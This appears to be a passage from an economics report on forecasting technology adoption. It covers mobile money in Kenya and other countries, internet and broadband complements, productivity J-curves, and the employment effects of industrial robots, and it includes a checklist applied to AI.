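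In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, William Jack and Tavneet Suri (2014) followed a panel of households as the share using M-Pesa rose from 43 to 70 percent. After a shock such as illness, a lost job or a failed harvest, households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7 percent, while households with it did not cut theirs. Users received more money from friends and relatives, and from a wider range of them.

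Families that adopt a new service may also be better connected or better organised, and so better able to cope without it. Jack and Suri therefore also used the fourfold growth of the agent network, which gave some households easier access than others for reasons largely beyond their control, and the result held up. M-Pesa worked as insurance by making it easier to send money to whoever needed it, which does not by itself make a country more productive.

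In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) compared how households were living by 2014 in places that had gained many M-Pesa agents in the service's early years and places that had gained few. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all Kenyan households, out of poverty, with larger gains where a woman headed the household. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business or retail work.

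Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere disputed these findings in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* (2019). They argued that Suri and Jack overlooked how many tiny businesses fail and how often a new stall takes customers from an existing one. They also pointed to growing household debt from mobile phone loans and to the profits that Safaricom pays its shareholders, including foreign ones.

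The objection about displaced businesses is serious because a survey that compares households can miss the displacement. If a woman near a mobile money agent opens a shop and takes customers from a woman further away, the first woman's gain and the second woman's loss both widen the measured gap between their areas, which overstates the effect. The objection applies less to the 2014 result, which is about families getting through a bad month and doesn't depend on anyone starting a business. A forecaster can therefore rely more on the insurance effect than on the national poverty figure.

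### The same service under other rules

Vodacom, a sister company of Safaricom, launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010 and hoped for 10 million users within three years. It closed the service in June 2016 with about 76,000 active users. More than half of South African adults had bank accounts when the service started, and supermarkets offered cheap money transfers, so most people already had another way to send money. The rules also required Vodacom to work through a bank.

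Nigeria had many more people without bank accounts, so it looked more like Kenya. But its central bank's 2009 rules let banks and other licensed firms run mobile money and barred telephone companies from leading a service. In 2017, 6 percent of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account, compared with 73 percent of Kenyans, according to the World Bank's Global Findex survey. In 2018 the central bank introduced a new type of licence through which telephone companies could enter the market, and the subsidiaries of two large operators began service in 2022.

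Nigeria also had no operator as dominant as Safaricom, so comparing it with Kenya cannot prove that the rules made the difference. David Evans and Alexis Pirchio (2015) compared 22 developing countries in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite in Some Developing Countries but Flounder in Most*. They found that heavy regulation generally kept mobile money from taking off, especially when regulators insisted that banks play the central role or imposed strict rules on agents and identity checks. Twenty-two countries are too few to rule out every other explanation, but the pattern is consistent enough that a forecaster should check the rules before looking at income.

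India and Brazil took a different route. India's government ran a drive to open basic bank accounts, and the share of adults with an account rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 80 percent in 2017. In 2016 the National Payments Corporation of India, which banks own and the central bank supervises, launched the Unified Payments Interface. It lets people send money between accounts at different banks using whichever app they like, and it handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025. Vodafone had also brought M-Pesa to India but shut it down in 2019.

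Brazil's central bank built its own instant payment system, Pix, and launched it in November 2020. It required large banks to offer Pix and made it free for individuals. More than 150 million people have used it.

| Country | Who could lead the service | What people already had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A telephone company | Phones, few bank accounts | Most adults use mobile money |
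| South Africa | A telephone company with a bank | Bank accounts and shop transfers | M-Pesa closed in 2016 |
| Nigeria | Banks and licensed firms, but no telephone companies until after 2018 | Phones, few bank accounts | 6 percent of adults in 2017 |
| India | Banks, through a shared system | New bank accounts for most adults | About 20 billion payments a month |
| Brazil | Banks, through a central bank system | Bank accounts for most adults | More than 150 million users |

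Kenya, India and Brazil skipped different stages. Many Kenyans went from cash to phone payments without a bank account. Many Indians and Brazilians had a bank account but never needed a credit card, and small shops there could take electronic payments without buying a card machine. In both India and Brazil, the state built a system that every bank could use, so digital payments did not depend on a single dominant telephone company. Bank-led rules therefore do not always hold digital payments back. They did the most harm where regulators gave banks control and banks had little reason to serve poor customers.

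Mobile money has kept growing. According to Global Findex, 40 percent of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27 percent in 2021. The industry body counted 2.1 billion registered accounts worldwide in 2024, of which 514 million were active in a given month. About three in four accounts were idle that month, so here too the headline number is a better measure of how far the technology has spread than of how much people use it.

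### What a forecast from Kenya in 2010 would have got wrong

An adviser in 2010 who had seen a third of Kenyans sign up for mobile money within about four years might have expected the same elsewhere. In Nigeria, with about 160 million people, that would have meant more than 50 million users by the middle of the decade. She might have expected even faster growth in South Africa, which was richer and had more phones, and Vodacom made roughly this mistake there.

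The forecaster could have avoided much of the error with facts available at the time. Nigeria had published its rules in 2009, surveys showed how many South Africans had bank accounts, and Safaricom's share of the Kenyan market was publicly known. All three were reasons to expect Kenya to be unusual, but a forecaster who studied only Kenya could not know which of its many features mattered until failures elsewhere showed it.

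A forecaster could not have foreseen India's and Brazil's instant payment systems, because nobody had built them yet. Even a careful one would have measured progress by the number of mobile money accounts and missed the arrival of a substitute. The best remedy is to forecast the task people want to do, such as paying somebody far away, and to allow for several technologies that could do it.

Mobile money's success in Kenya was a good guide to some other countries. It also spread widely in Tanzania, Uganda and later Ghana, where many people had phones but no bank account. A forecast based only on South Africa, where mobile money failed, would have been wrong for all three.

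### A checklist, applied to AI

The evidence from phones and payments suggests six questions to ask before predicting that a country will skip a stage.

1. Does the new technology do the older one's job without help from it?
2. Can somebody start small and expand from the income?
3. Does the country already have everything else the technology needs?
4. Is experience with the older technology of little use with the new one?
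5. Do the rules allow the organisation best placed to offer it?
6. Do people lack a good alternative, and can they afford this one?

Landlines and bank branches were expensive networks that mobile phones made partly unnecessary. AI does not replace the infrastructure a chatbot needs, which includes power, a device and a connection. Twenty-eight percent of Africans use mobile internet on their own device, which is a rough ceiling on the share who could use a chatbot regularly today. Shared phones raise that ceiling, and so would AI services that work by voice call or text message on a basic phone.

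The obstacles to adopting AI differ from those to adopting basic phones. Vodafone's surveys in rural Africa found that people without electricity at home still used mobile phones, since a basic phone needs little power and neighbours can share it. Smartphones need charging more often and cost more than basic phones. The World Bank finds that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. GSMA (2026) warns that rising component prices could leave billions without access to AI.

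A country with few farm advisers or radiologists might use AI for some of their work before training enough people. This would be leapfrogging in the same sense as M-Pesa, provided the AI can do the work without an expert. The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser is a reason for caution, because struggling owners did worse with it. They needed judgement about which advice to follow, which a good human adviser helps supply.

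Richer countries also have an advantage in experience. In the theory of Brezis and colleagues, a newcomer can overtake the leader only if the leader's experience is of little use with the new technology. Experience is useful with AI, since the World Bank reports that firms have adopted it quickly partly because they already used other digital technologies. A company that keeps its sales records in a notebook, for example, has to type them in before it can use AI on them.

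Low wages help the newcomer in that theory but can hold it back with AI. In the theory, labour is the only cost, so low wages make up for an unfamiliar technique. AI often saves labour at a price that is similar everywhere. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself after one hour saved by a clerk who earns $20 an hour, but only after ten hours saved by one who earns $2. Cheaper AI would narrow this gap, just as prepaid credit did for phones.

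Regulation deserves as much attention with AI as it did with mobile money. If only a doctor may legally read an X-ray, an AI tool can help a country's doctors work faster but cannot do the work of the doctors the country lacks. Two countries with the same phones, incomes and shortage of doctors could get very different results from the same software if their laws differ, as Kenya and Nigeria did with mobile payments.

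## Judging what a technology needs around it: the internet

Mobile money did far better in Kenya than in Nigeria, and payment rules were probably part of the reason. The internet allows many more comparisons of this kind, because it reached almost every country, and within each one some towns, firms and workers had it years before others. Economists have found large gains from it in some places and none in others.

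### Four numbers, not two

A complement to a technology is something that raises the gain from using it. To test whether something is a complement, a forecaster needs four numbers: output with and without the technology, in places that have the supposed complement and in places that don't. The table gives made-up weekly output figures for four groups of workshops.

| | Without internet | With internet | Gain from internet |
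|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable electricity | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| Reliable electricity | 120 | 140 | 20 |

The measure of complementarity is the difference between the two gains:

(140 − 120) − (102 − 100) = 18

A positive result means that electricity and the internet are complements. Zero would mean that each helps by the same amount with or without the other, and a negative result would mean that they are substitutes, as bank accounts and mobile money were in South Africa. Reliable electricity also adds more to a workshop with internet (38 units) than to one without it (20 units), so a government has more reason to fix the power supply once workshops are online.

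Separate averages for the internet and reliable electricity hide how much the effect of each depends on the other. In a survey with equal numbers of workshops from the four groups, the internet adds 11 units on average and reliable electricity adds 29. These averages are correct, but no workshop gains 11 units from the internet, which adds 20 where electricity is reliable and 2 where it isn't. In a country where one workshop in ten has reliable electricity, the average gain from the internet is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 units. Where nine in ten have it, the average gain is 18.2. A forecaster who uses 11 for both countries will predict nearly three times the true gain in the first and about three-fifths of it in the second.

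Whether something looks like a complement to the internet can also depend on whether gains are measured in units or percentages. If the internet raises a small workshop's output from 100 to 110 units and a large one's from 200 to 220, the large workshop gains twice as many units, but both gain 10 percent. Economists usually estimate effects in percentages, so forecasters should check for complements in percentages too. Otherwise, almost anything that rich places have will look like a complement.

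### Broadband and growth in rich countries

The best-known estimate for broadband covers the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As with telephones, people in richer countries buy more broadband anyway. Czernich, Falck and colleagues, in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, got around this by using the telephone and cable television networks that early broadband ran over. A country that already had many of these lines could connect more homes, so the economists used them to predict the ceiling of each country's S-shaped adoption curve, then related growth to the predicted spread of broadband. Between 1996 and 2007, a country with 10 more broadband subscribers per 100 people grew 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points faster a year in income per head.

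Like the 2005 estimate for mobile phones, this estimate is too large to extrapolate. At 20 subscribers per 100 people, it implies 1.8 to 3 extra points of growth a year, when rich countries' income per head was growing by only about 2 percent a year in total. *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009), a summary from Munich's Ifo Institute, gives a more believable figure from the same research. Across 25 countries, income per head was 2.7 to 3.9 percent higher after broadband arrived than before. Spread over a decade, that is 0.3 or 0.4 points a year. The method also assumes that old cables affected growth only through broadband, which would be wrong if countries that laid many cables also had better-run firms.

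Even a sound estimate of broadband's effects in OECD countries may not apply to a country with few landlines. Africa had 2 million wired broadband subscriptions in 2012 and 51 million wireless ones. Landlines complemented broadband in rich countries, whereas African mobile operators mostly did without them and sold a different product.

Estimates from other countries can also measure different relationships. Cai and Wu, economists at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, studied Chinese cities from 2005 to 2019. They found that cities where broadband penetration grew by 10 percentage points more also had 0.4 points more growth in income per head. The OECD study relates growth to how many people have broadband, while the Chinese one relates it to how fast that number is rising, so the lower figure (0.4, against 0.9 to 1.5) doesn't show that China gained less.

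### Who gained in Norway, and who gained elsewhere

A national average doesn't show which workers benefited. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, by Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad (2015), examines this in Norway. The government paid for broadband access points in the early 2000s, but its limited budget meant some municipalities got them years before others. The economists linked this rollout to records of firms and their workers. Broadband raised the pay, employment and productivity of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers. Their explanation is that broadband helps people with abstract work, such as analysing a problem, and replaces some routine work, such as passing on information.

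*The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* (Hjort and Tian, 2025), a review of 153 studies, found that the internet does not favour educated workers everywhere. Some results resemble Norway's. Chinese firms with more educated workers gained more from faster connections, and in Tanzania mobile broadband particularly helped young, educated men. But in rural Nigeria the least educated also found more work. Among about 30,000 manufacturers in 38 poor countries, firms that used the internet more took on more production workers than office staff.

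Trade is one possible explanation for the difference. A clothing factory in a poor country that finds foreign customers online will need more people at sewing machines, even if the internet also saves some clerical work. In Norway, the internet's effect on tasks seems to have been stronger than any effect through trade. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a technology changes both the work inside a firm and what the firm can sell.

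### Cables to Africa, and a disputed result

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019), the most influential study of the internet and jobs in poor countries, shows how much an estimate can depend on a map. Ten undersea cables reached African coasts between 2009 and 2012, replacing slow links through older cables and satellites. Nobody can time projects this large precisely, so the exact year a country got its cable had little to do with how its economy was doing. The study compared people living next to the fibre lines on land with people a little further away, before and after the cables arrived.

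"The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa" is based on three sets of surveys covering 12 countries. After fast internet arrived, the employment rate rose more near the cable lines than farther away. The difference was 7.7 percentage points in one set, 4.6 in another and 2.2 in the third, which covered South Africa. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, yet employment rose about as much among people with little schooling as among others.

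Roodman (2024), in a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, questioned how Hjort and Poulsen decided who was connected. They counted people within about 560 metres of a fibre cable as connected and compared them with others up to 11 kilometres away. But most Africans get broadband from phone masts, which reach much further than 560 metres, and a cable can pass a village without serving it. The surveys also gave many locations only by place name, or shifted them by a kilometre or more to protect people's privacy.

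Roodman checked the zones against a 2014 map of 3G coverage. In one survey, places counted as connected were less likely to have 3G than places counted as unconnected. Wider zones, of 11 and 22 kilometres, matched the map much better. The average of the three job effects fell from 3.6 points to 2.6 after Roodman corrected some errors and locations, and to 0.4 or 0.5 with the wider zones. The margin of error on those last figures runs roughly from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.

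Wider zones also introduce error, because they count some people without service as connected, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Still, the 3G map is evidence for using them, and 3.6 points is no longer a safe figure to use in a forecast. Hjort and Tian, whose review shares an author with the cable study, call it "very difficult" to define how far a connection reaches.

### Supplying the missing piece

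Other studies have firmer designs, and Hjort and Tian collected them. Their results vary a great deal.

| Place | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Fibre lines reached more provinces | Real income up about 2% in the median province |
| Nigeria | Mobile broadband spread, 2010 to 2016 | Household consumption up about 6% |
| India | 4G reached farming areas | Farm households' income up 14% |
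| Philippines | Researchers chose at random where new phone masts went | Household income up 17% |
| Tanzania | Women received free smartphones | Household consumption per person up 20% |
| Kenya | Poor phone owners received free data | No significant change in work or consumption |
| China | An e-commerce scheme reached some of 100 villages | No significant change in production or income |

The Kenyan and Tanzanian trials seem to have had different results because the two groups lacked different things. The Kenyans already owned phones that could go online but had not used data in the past year. Free data increased their use only moderately, so the price of data was probably not what kept them offline. In Tanzania, a smartphone raised consumption three times as much as a basic phone did, which suggests that many of the women had lacked a suitable device. Although the trials involved different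 people in different countries, forecasters can learn from them that the gain from supplying one thing depends on whether it was what people lacked.

Two studies from Peru show a similar contrast. Internet connections in schools moderately raised maths scores, and the effect grew for later year groups. Internet at home made children better at using computers but did not significantly improve their schoolwork, because they used it for entertainment. Children may need lessons and a teacher for the internet to help them learn school subjects.

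Electricity and know-how both seem to affect how much firms gain from the internet. After the undersea cables arrived in Africa, the probability of foreign investment rose by 18 percentage points in finance and 12 in technology services, but mostly in countries with reliable electricity. In Liberia, researchers ran short courses that taught small suppliers how to bid for contracts from large buyers. Nearly all of the benefit went to firms with internet access.

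In Rwanda, land titles and mobile internet complemented each other. The government carried out a land reform, and 3G happened to reach some areas and not others. Where people had both, borrowers moved from small lenders to commercial banks, used their land as collateral and got better terms. A fast connection lets a bank check a title quickly, which makes both the title and the connection more useful.

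The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, *Digital Dividends*, names three "analog complements" to digital technology: rules that let firms compete, skills that let workers use the technology, and institutions that answer to the public. It argues that automation without skills brings inequality, large digital firms without competition bring concentration, and more information without accountable government brings control over citizens. A forecaster can use the three complements as a checklist of what to measure, but the report does not estimate how much of the gain from digital technology a country loses when one of them is weak.

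Surveys of firms can help distinguish owning a technology from using it. Cirera, Comin and Cruz (2022), in *Bridging the Technological Divide*, surveyed firms in 11 countries, from Malawi and Bangladesh to Poland and South Korea. They asked which methods a firm used for each part of its work, such as designing clothes or arranging goods in a shop. Among firms with computers and the internet, a large share still relied mostly on simpler methods.

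Cirera and colleagues found that competition was a top reason for firms to adopt new technology, while weak demand and limited ability within the firm were the main obstacles. The least capable firms also tended to overestimate how advanced they were, so a survey that asks managers how modern their firm is will understate how far behind those firms are. Firms skipped few stages. There was no sign of leapfrogging in the spread of newer technologies in particular industries, and farmers did not jump to renting tractors through digital platforms. The researchers conclude that good infrastructure is necessary but not sufficient, and that governments should pay more attention to how well firms use what they have.

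### The productivity surge that Europe missed

A forecast for one rich country based on another's experience can also be wrong if complements are missing. *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, 2008) reports that from 1973 to 1995, output per hour worked grew by 1.2 percent a year in the United States and 2.4 percent in the 15 countries that made up the European Union in 1995. Between 1995 and 2006, American growth rose to 2.3 percent while European growth fell to 1.5. Much of the American acceleration came in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail, wholesale and finance.

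A forecaster who saw the American surge in productivity growth beginning in the late 1990s might have expected the same in Europe, where firms could buy the same computers and software at similar prices. She would have added the American acceleration of 1.1 points to Europe's previous rate and projected growth of 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, European output per hour would have risen by 46 percent over 11 years, but it rose by about 18 percent. Assuming a delay would not have corrected the forecast, because Europe had no comparable surge in the following decade either, and by then American growth had slowed.

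European leaders had similar hopes. In Lisbon in March 2000, they set out to build a leading knowledge-based economy and called growth of around 3 percent a year a realistic prospect if their reforms went ahead. Growth averaged less than 2 percent over the next five years. Some of the shortfall had other causes, including a worldwide slowdown after the bubble in technology shares burst. Europe had also largely finished catching up with American methods from earlier decades, which would have lowered its growth with or without computers.

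Economists then had to work out what Europe lacked. Strict rules on shop sizes, opening hours and dismissals were an obvious possible explanation, since they could stop firms from reorganising around computers. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) separated the effects of the country from those of the firm by studying American-owned firms in Europe, which worked under European law and hired European staff. These firms got more output from their computers than other multinationals in Europe did, and their advantage was largest in the industries that had driven the surge in the United States.

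The economists also found that computers in British workplaces raised output by more after an American firm took over. Takeovers by multinationals from other countries brought no such improvement. Using a survey of management practices, the economists traced most of the American advantage to whether firms promoted and rewarded good performers and dealt with poor ones.

This is strong evidence that management was a complement to computers, because the law and the workforce stayed the same when the owner changed. But European regulation may also have played a part. Britain's labour law was already closer to America's than that of most continental countries, and strict dismissal rules might have stopped a new owner in France or Italy from making the same changes. American multinationals are also unusually successful firms, so not every European company could have matched them by copying their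 promotion policies.

If the forecaster had looked only at infrastructure, schooling and income, she would have judged Europe ready for the internet. But the difference came from something few people were measuring across countries at the time.

### Why gains can arrive late

If a country has adopted a technology but shows no economic gain, it may lack something the technology needs, or it may still be building it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and eight years later American productivity began to accelerate.

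*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains such delays. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to redesign their work, retrain staff and write new software. This is investment, like building a factory, but national statistics miss much of it because its results aren't sold.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. In the first year after it buys new software, ten of them spend all their time redesigning how the firm works, and the firm sells 90 units. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they don't count the new procedures the firm has also produced. Two years later all 100 workers are back in production and make 115 units. Statisticians record a 28 percent rise from the low point and credit it to productivity, even though part of it is the return on the earlier investment.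 On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J.

In growth accounts, the error works roughly as follows:

measured productivity growth = true growth − (hidden investment's share of output × growth in hidden investment) + (hidden capital's share of income × growth in hidden capital)

Early on, firms quickly increase their hidden investment and have little hidden capital, so measured growth is too low. Later, the investment levels off while the capital it created is still growing, so measured growth is too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment related to computers and software would raise US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent.

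The estimate of hidden investment is based partly on stock market values, assuming that investors will pay more for a firm that has reorganised itself well. If investors were too optimistic about technology firms, the estimate is too high. The theory is also easy to misuse, because anyone can explain away a disappointing technology by saying that the gains are still coming, as a European forecaster could have done every year from 1995 onwards.

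A forecaster can guard against this by checking whether firms are spending on training and redesigning jobs. If they are, weak productivity figures may be the early dip in the J-curve. If they have only bought the technology, they have built no hidden capital to produce a later gain. The forecaster should also say in advance when she expects the gains to appear, so that a long delay counts against the forecast.

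### Technology designed for somewhere else

Sometimes a country has the usual complements and still gains little because the technology suits conditions elsewhere. Economists study this problem under the term "appropriate technology." Acemoglu and colleagues include a mismatch between the latest techniques and the needs of local firms in their model of how poorer countries catch up. In the model, the mismatch slows adoption and reduces the gain from each technique firms adopt, so the country ends up further behind the leaders.

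Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti set out one cause of the mismatch in 2001. Inventors in rich countries design for their own market, which has many skilled workers. A poor country can use the same machines and software, but fewer of its people have the skills the designers assumed, so its productivity will be lower even if every technology is free and available immediately. Similarly, in agriculture, a seed that resists the insects of Iowa may do little for a farmer in Malawi whose crop faces different insects.

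A government can supply a missing complement by training workers or repairing the power grid, but if a seed resists an insect that isn't the local pest, somebody has to breed another seed. Companies will do that when the market is large enough to pay for it, so small and poor countries may wait longest. A forecaster should therefore ask whom the developers designed the technology for, as well as whether the country has the complements it needs.

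### Do good institutions just mean higher income?

Much of this evidence may not separate the effect of institutions from the effect of income, because rich countries are ahead on almost everything. The internet may help more in countries with good institutions only because people there are richer.

Studies that compare whole countries are most open to this objection. Mitchell (2016), in *Factors Influencing the Diffusion of Information and Communications Technology*, related the use of mobile phones, the internet and broadband in 144 countries to economic, geographic and institutional conditions. Such a study can include both income and institutions, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a researcher has 40 countries, and the correlation between income and the quality of institutions is 0.9. Income then accounts for 81 percent of the variation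 in institutions, leaving 19 percent. Her estimate of the effect of institutions is about as precise as it would be with roughly 8 countries (40 × 0.19) where the two were unrelated.

Holding income constant can also hide a real effect. If good courts made a country rich, comparing it only with countries of the same income leaves out part of the courts' effect.

The African evidence on electricity and foreign investment has a less obvious weakness. The cables arrived at times that had little to do with local conditions, so researchers can fairly credit them with the rise in investment. But the countries with reliable electricity were probably richer too, and their wealth might explain why investors came. To find out why a technology had a larger effect in one place than in another, researchers also need the complement, in this case reliable electricity, to vary for reasons unrelated to income.

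Some designs meet this condition. In Rwanda, researchers could use variation in both the land reform and 3G coverage under one government. In Liberia, researchers decided which firms received training, but not which had internet access. When American firms bought British workplaces, management changed while the country's income and laws did not. Changes in a single rule can also help, if researchers can compare the firms it affects with similar firms it does not.

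Acemoglu and colleagues list studies that compare districts of the same country whose institutions differed in the past. Melissa Dell compares places on either side of the boundary of a colonial forced-labour system in Peru. Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compare Indian districts where British rulers gave landlords control over land revenue with districts where they did not. A researcher could add the rollout of broadband to such a comparison and check whether its gains stop at the old boundary. Incomes often differ across these boundaries too, since the old institutions had lasting effects, but the neighbouring districts share a national government, a currency and usually a climate.

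Better institutions do not always mean a larger gain from technology. Researchers who studied 4G and farm incomes in India argue that farmers benefited more from the internet than from call and text services because they did not have to trust the state to use it. The internet was partly a substitute for a weak institution. A forecaster who assumed that weak government always reduces the gains from technology would have got the direction of that effect wrong for these farmers.

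The sceptic's point may hardly matter for an ordinary country. If income and institutions usually go together, income alone will predict the gain fairly well, whichever of them is the cause. The cause matters for countries whose institutions are stronger or weaker than their income would suggest. Nigeria was richer than Kenya when Kenyans took up mobile money, so a forecast based on income would have put Nigeria ahead. The cause also matters to a ministry considering a rule change, because it wants to know what the change would do if the country's income stayed the same.

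## Judging whether effects have the same sign everywhere: industrial robots

The main uncertainty in forecasting how industrial robots will affect a country is whether employment will rise or fall, whereas for the internet it is the size of the gain. Economists have found that robots reduced employment in the United States, left it about unchanged in Germany and raised it in Japan.

An industrial robot is a machine that factories can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly. A loom or a lift is not one, because it has a single purpose. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes counts by country and industry from 1993 onwards. Most of the studies below use its figures, so they at least count the same kind of machine.

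### How a robot can remove jobs and add them

When a robot takes over a task, the factory needs fewer people for the same output, which economists call displacement. But robots also lower costs, so the factory can cut its prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that robots can't do. Customers who save money on cars may also spend more on other things. This is the productivity effect. Finally, robots can create new tasks, such as programming and maintaining them. Put together:

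change in demand for workers = − work that robots take over + extra work because costs fall + work in new tasks

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) use a more detailed version that also allows industries with robots to grow at the expense of others. That growth matters only if those industries employ unusually many or few people for their size, and the economists found little sign of this in the United States.

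Suppose a factory's only cost is the wages of its 100 workers. Robots take over a tenth of the work and do it 30 percent more cheaply, the saving Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their calculations. This eliminates ten jobs and cuts total costs by 3 percent. If the factory cuts its prices by 3 percent and sales rise by 3 percent, the remaining 90 jobs grow to about 93. Two technicians to look after the robots bring the total to about 95.

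If customers respond more strongly and sales rise by 12 percent, the factory has 103 workers after installing the same robots. If the robots save only 10 percent on each task, costs fall by 1 percent, and the factory ends up with 96 workers even with the more responsive customers. Robots that are only slightly cheaper than people are therefore the most likely to reduce employment.

### Comparing towns by what they make

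Economists can't learn much by checking whether firms with robots have more workers, because a firm with growing sales may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each one, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it had:

robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry)

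If car makers install 50 new robots per thousand workers and no other industry installs any, a town with 20 percent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 10, and a town with 2 percent has an exposure of 1. If robots reduce employment, the first town should do worse than the second. The calculation assumes that an industry adopts robots at the same rate wherever its factories are.

American car makers might also have bought robots for reasons that affected jobs directly, such as a union winning higher wages. To avoid this problem, the economists used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to predict adoption in the same American industries. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, and a wage dispute in Detroit would not affect how many robots an Italian factory bought. European adoption is used here as an instrument, a variable that affects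 the cause under study and affects the outcome only through that cause.

The method assumes that nothing else affected the same industries in both Europe and the United States and also reduced employment in the American towns that relied on them. Competition from China could violate this assumption if it hurt the industries that were adopting robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to robots had little relation to exposure to Chinese imports. Exposed areas had also followed a similar path to other areas between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread.

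The estimated job loss became larger when the economists dropped the ten areas most exposed to robots, including Detroit. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to come mostly from comparing Detroit with everywhere else, even though car makers owned 38 percent of the robots in the IFR's data.

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers in an area reduced the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly pay by 0.77 percent, compared with other areas. That is about six fewer jobs per robot. One robot per thousand workers is roughly the difference in exposure between Omaha and Pittsburgh.

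### The results side by side

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) studied the same question in *Robots at Work* by comparing industries across 17 mostly rich countries, using instruments based on the kinds of task that robots can do. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American method to German social security records.

Japan adopted robots so early that no other country could serve as a guide to its adoption. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, therefore used robot prices. The price of welding robots fell much faster than that of assembly robots, so robot prices fell more for industries that do a lot of welding, for reasons largely unrelated to their own sales.

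In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang (2022) followed Chinese households in places with different exposure to robots. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Marius Faber (2020) studied Mexican areas that sell to the United States and measured their exposure to American robots.

| Place and years | What the economists compared | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
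| 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Industries in different countries | No significant change in total; smaller share for low-skilled workers |
| United States, 1990–2007 | 722 commuting zones | Down 0.39 points of the population per extra robot per thousand workers |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | 402 districts | No significant change in total; 1.7 factory jobs lost per robot, and about 2 gained elsewhere |
| Japan, 1978–2017 | 13 industries, then commuting zones | Up 0.44% in an industry when its robots get 1% cheaper; up 1.9% in an area per extra robot per thousand workers |
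| China, 2010s | People in more and less exposed places | Down 7.5% for a typical (one standard deviation) difference in exposure |
| Mexico, 1990–2015 | Areas more and less exposed to American robots | Down |

The Chinese figure looks the most alarming, but it describes a different-sized change in exposure, so it can't be ranked against the American one.

The studies agree much more about productivity. Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. In the United States, output grew faster in the industries that adopted the most robots, even as they cut jobs. In Japan, cheaper robots raised an industry's output. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that robots raise productivity, but the evidence on employment is mixed.

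Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic (2024) pooled 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. They found that researchers were more likely to publish negative estimates and that the average effect was negligible after correcting for this. Anne Jurkat, Rainer Klump and Florian Schneider (2023) reached a similar conclusion about wages from 53 papers. But an average near zero could mean that robots do little anywhere, or that they reduce jobs in some countries and add them in others.

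### What happened outside the factory

The American and German results differ less inside factories than the totals suggest. In the United States, manufacturing accounted for a little over a third of the lost jobs, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate. That is slightly more than two of the six jobs per robot, against 1.7 in Germany. (Dauth and colleagues, using their own comparison, put German displacement at about half the American level.)

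The two countries differed more in the rest of the local economy. American workers who lost jobs or took lower pay spent less, and employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services. In Germany, each robot was associated with about two extra jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that serve other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies. The estimate of those gains is imprecise, but the German data make a total job loss as large as the American one unlikely.

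German factories also shrank differently, mostly by hiring fewer young people, who found work in services instead. Workers who already had a factory job became more likely to stay with the same employer, and about three-quarters of that effect came from people who moved into a different occupation there, often one with less routine work. Workers who did have to leave their factory lost significant earnings, so some people were worse off even though total employment did not change.

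In Japan, an extra robot per thousand workers raised an area's employment by 1.9 percent, but it also raised the population by 1.8 percent, so the employment rate hardly changed, as in Germany. Average hours fell by 1.9 percent, so total hours worked stayed about the same. Hourly pay rose by 4 percent. Japan's result is clearly better for workers than America's, but whether robots "created jobs" there depends on whether one counts workers, hours or the employment rate.

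### Which explanations economists have tested

In both the American and the Japanese models, when robots get cheaper at tasks they already do, they displace nobody and raise the demand for workers. Robots displace workers when they move into new tasks. Adachi and colleagues used robot prices as a proxy for both changes, so their estimate may put more weight on the change that displaces nobody.

Method probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied the American method to Japan with the IFR's data, and found no clear link between robots and total employment but a positive one in manufacturing. Germany's result also came from the American method.

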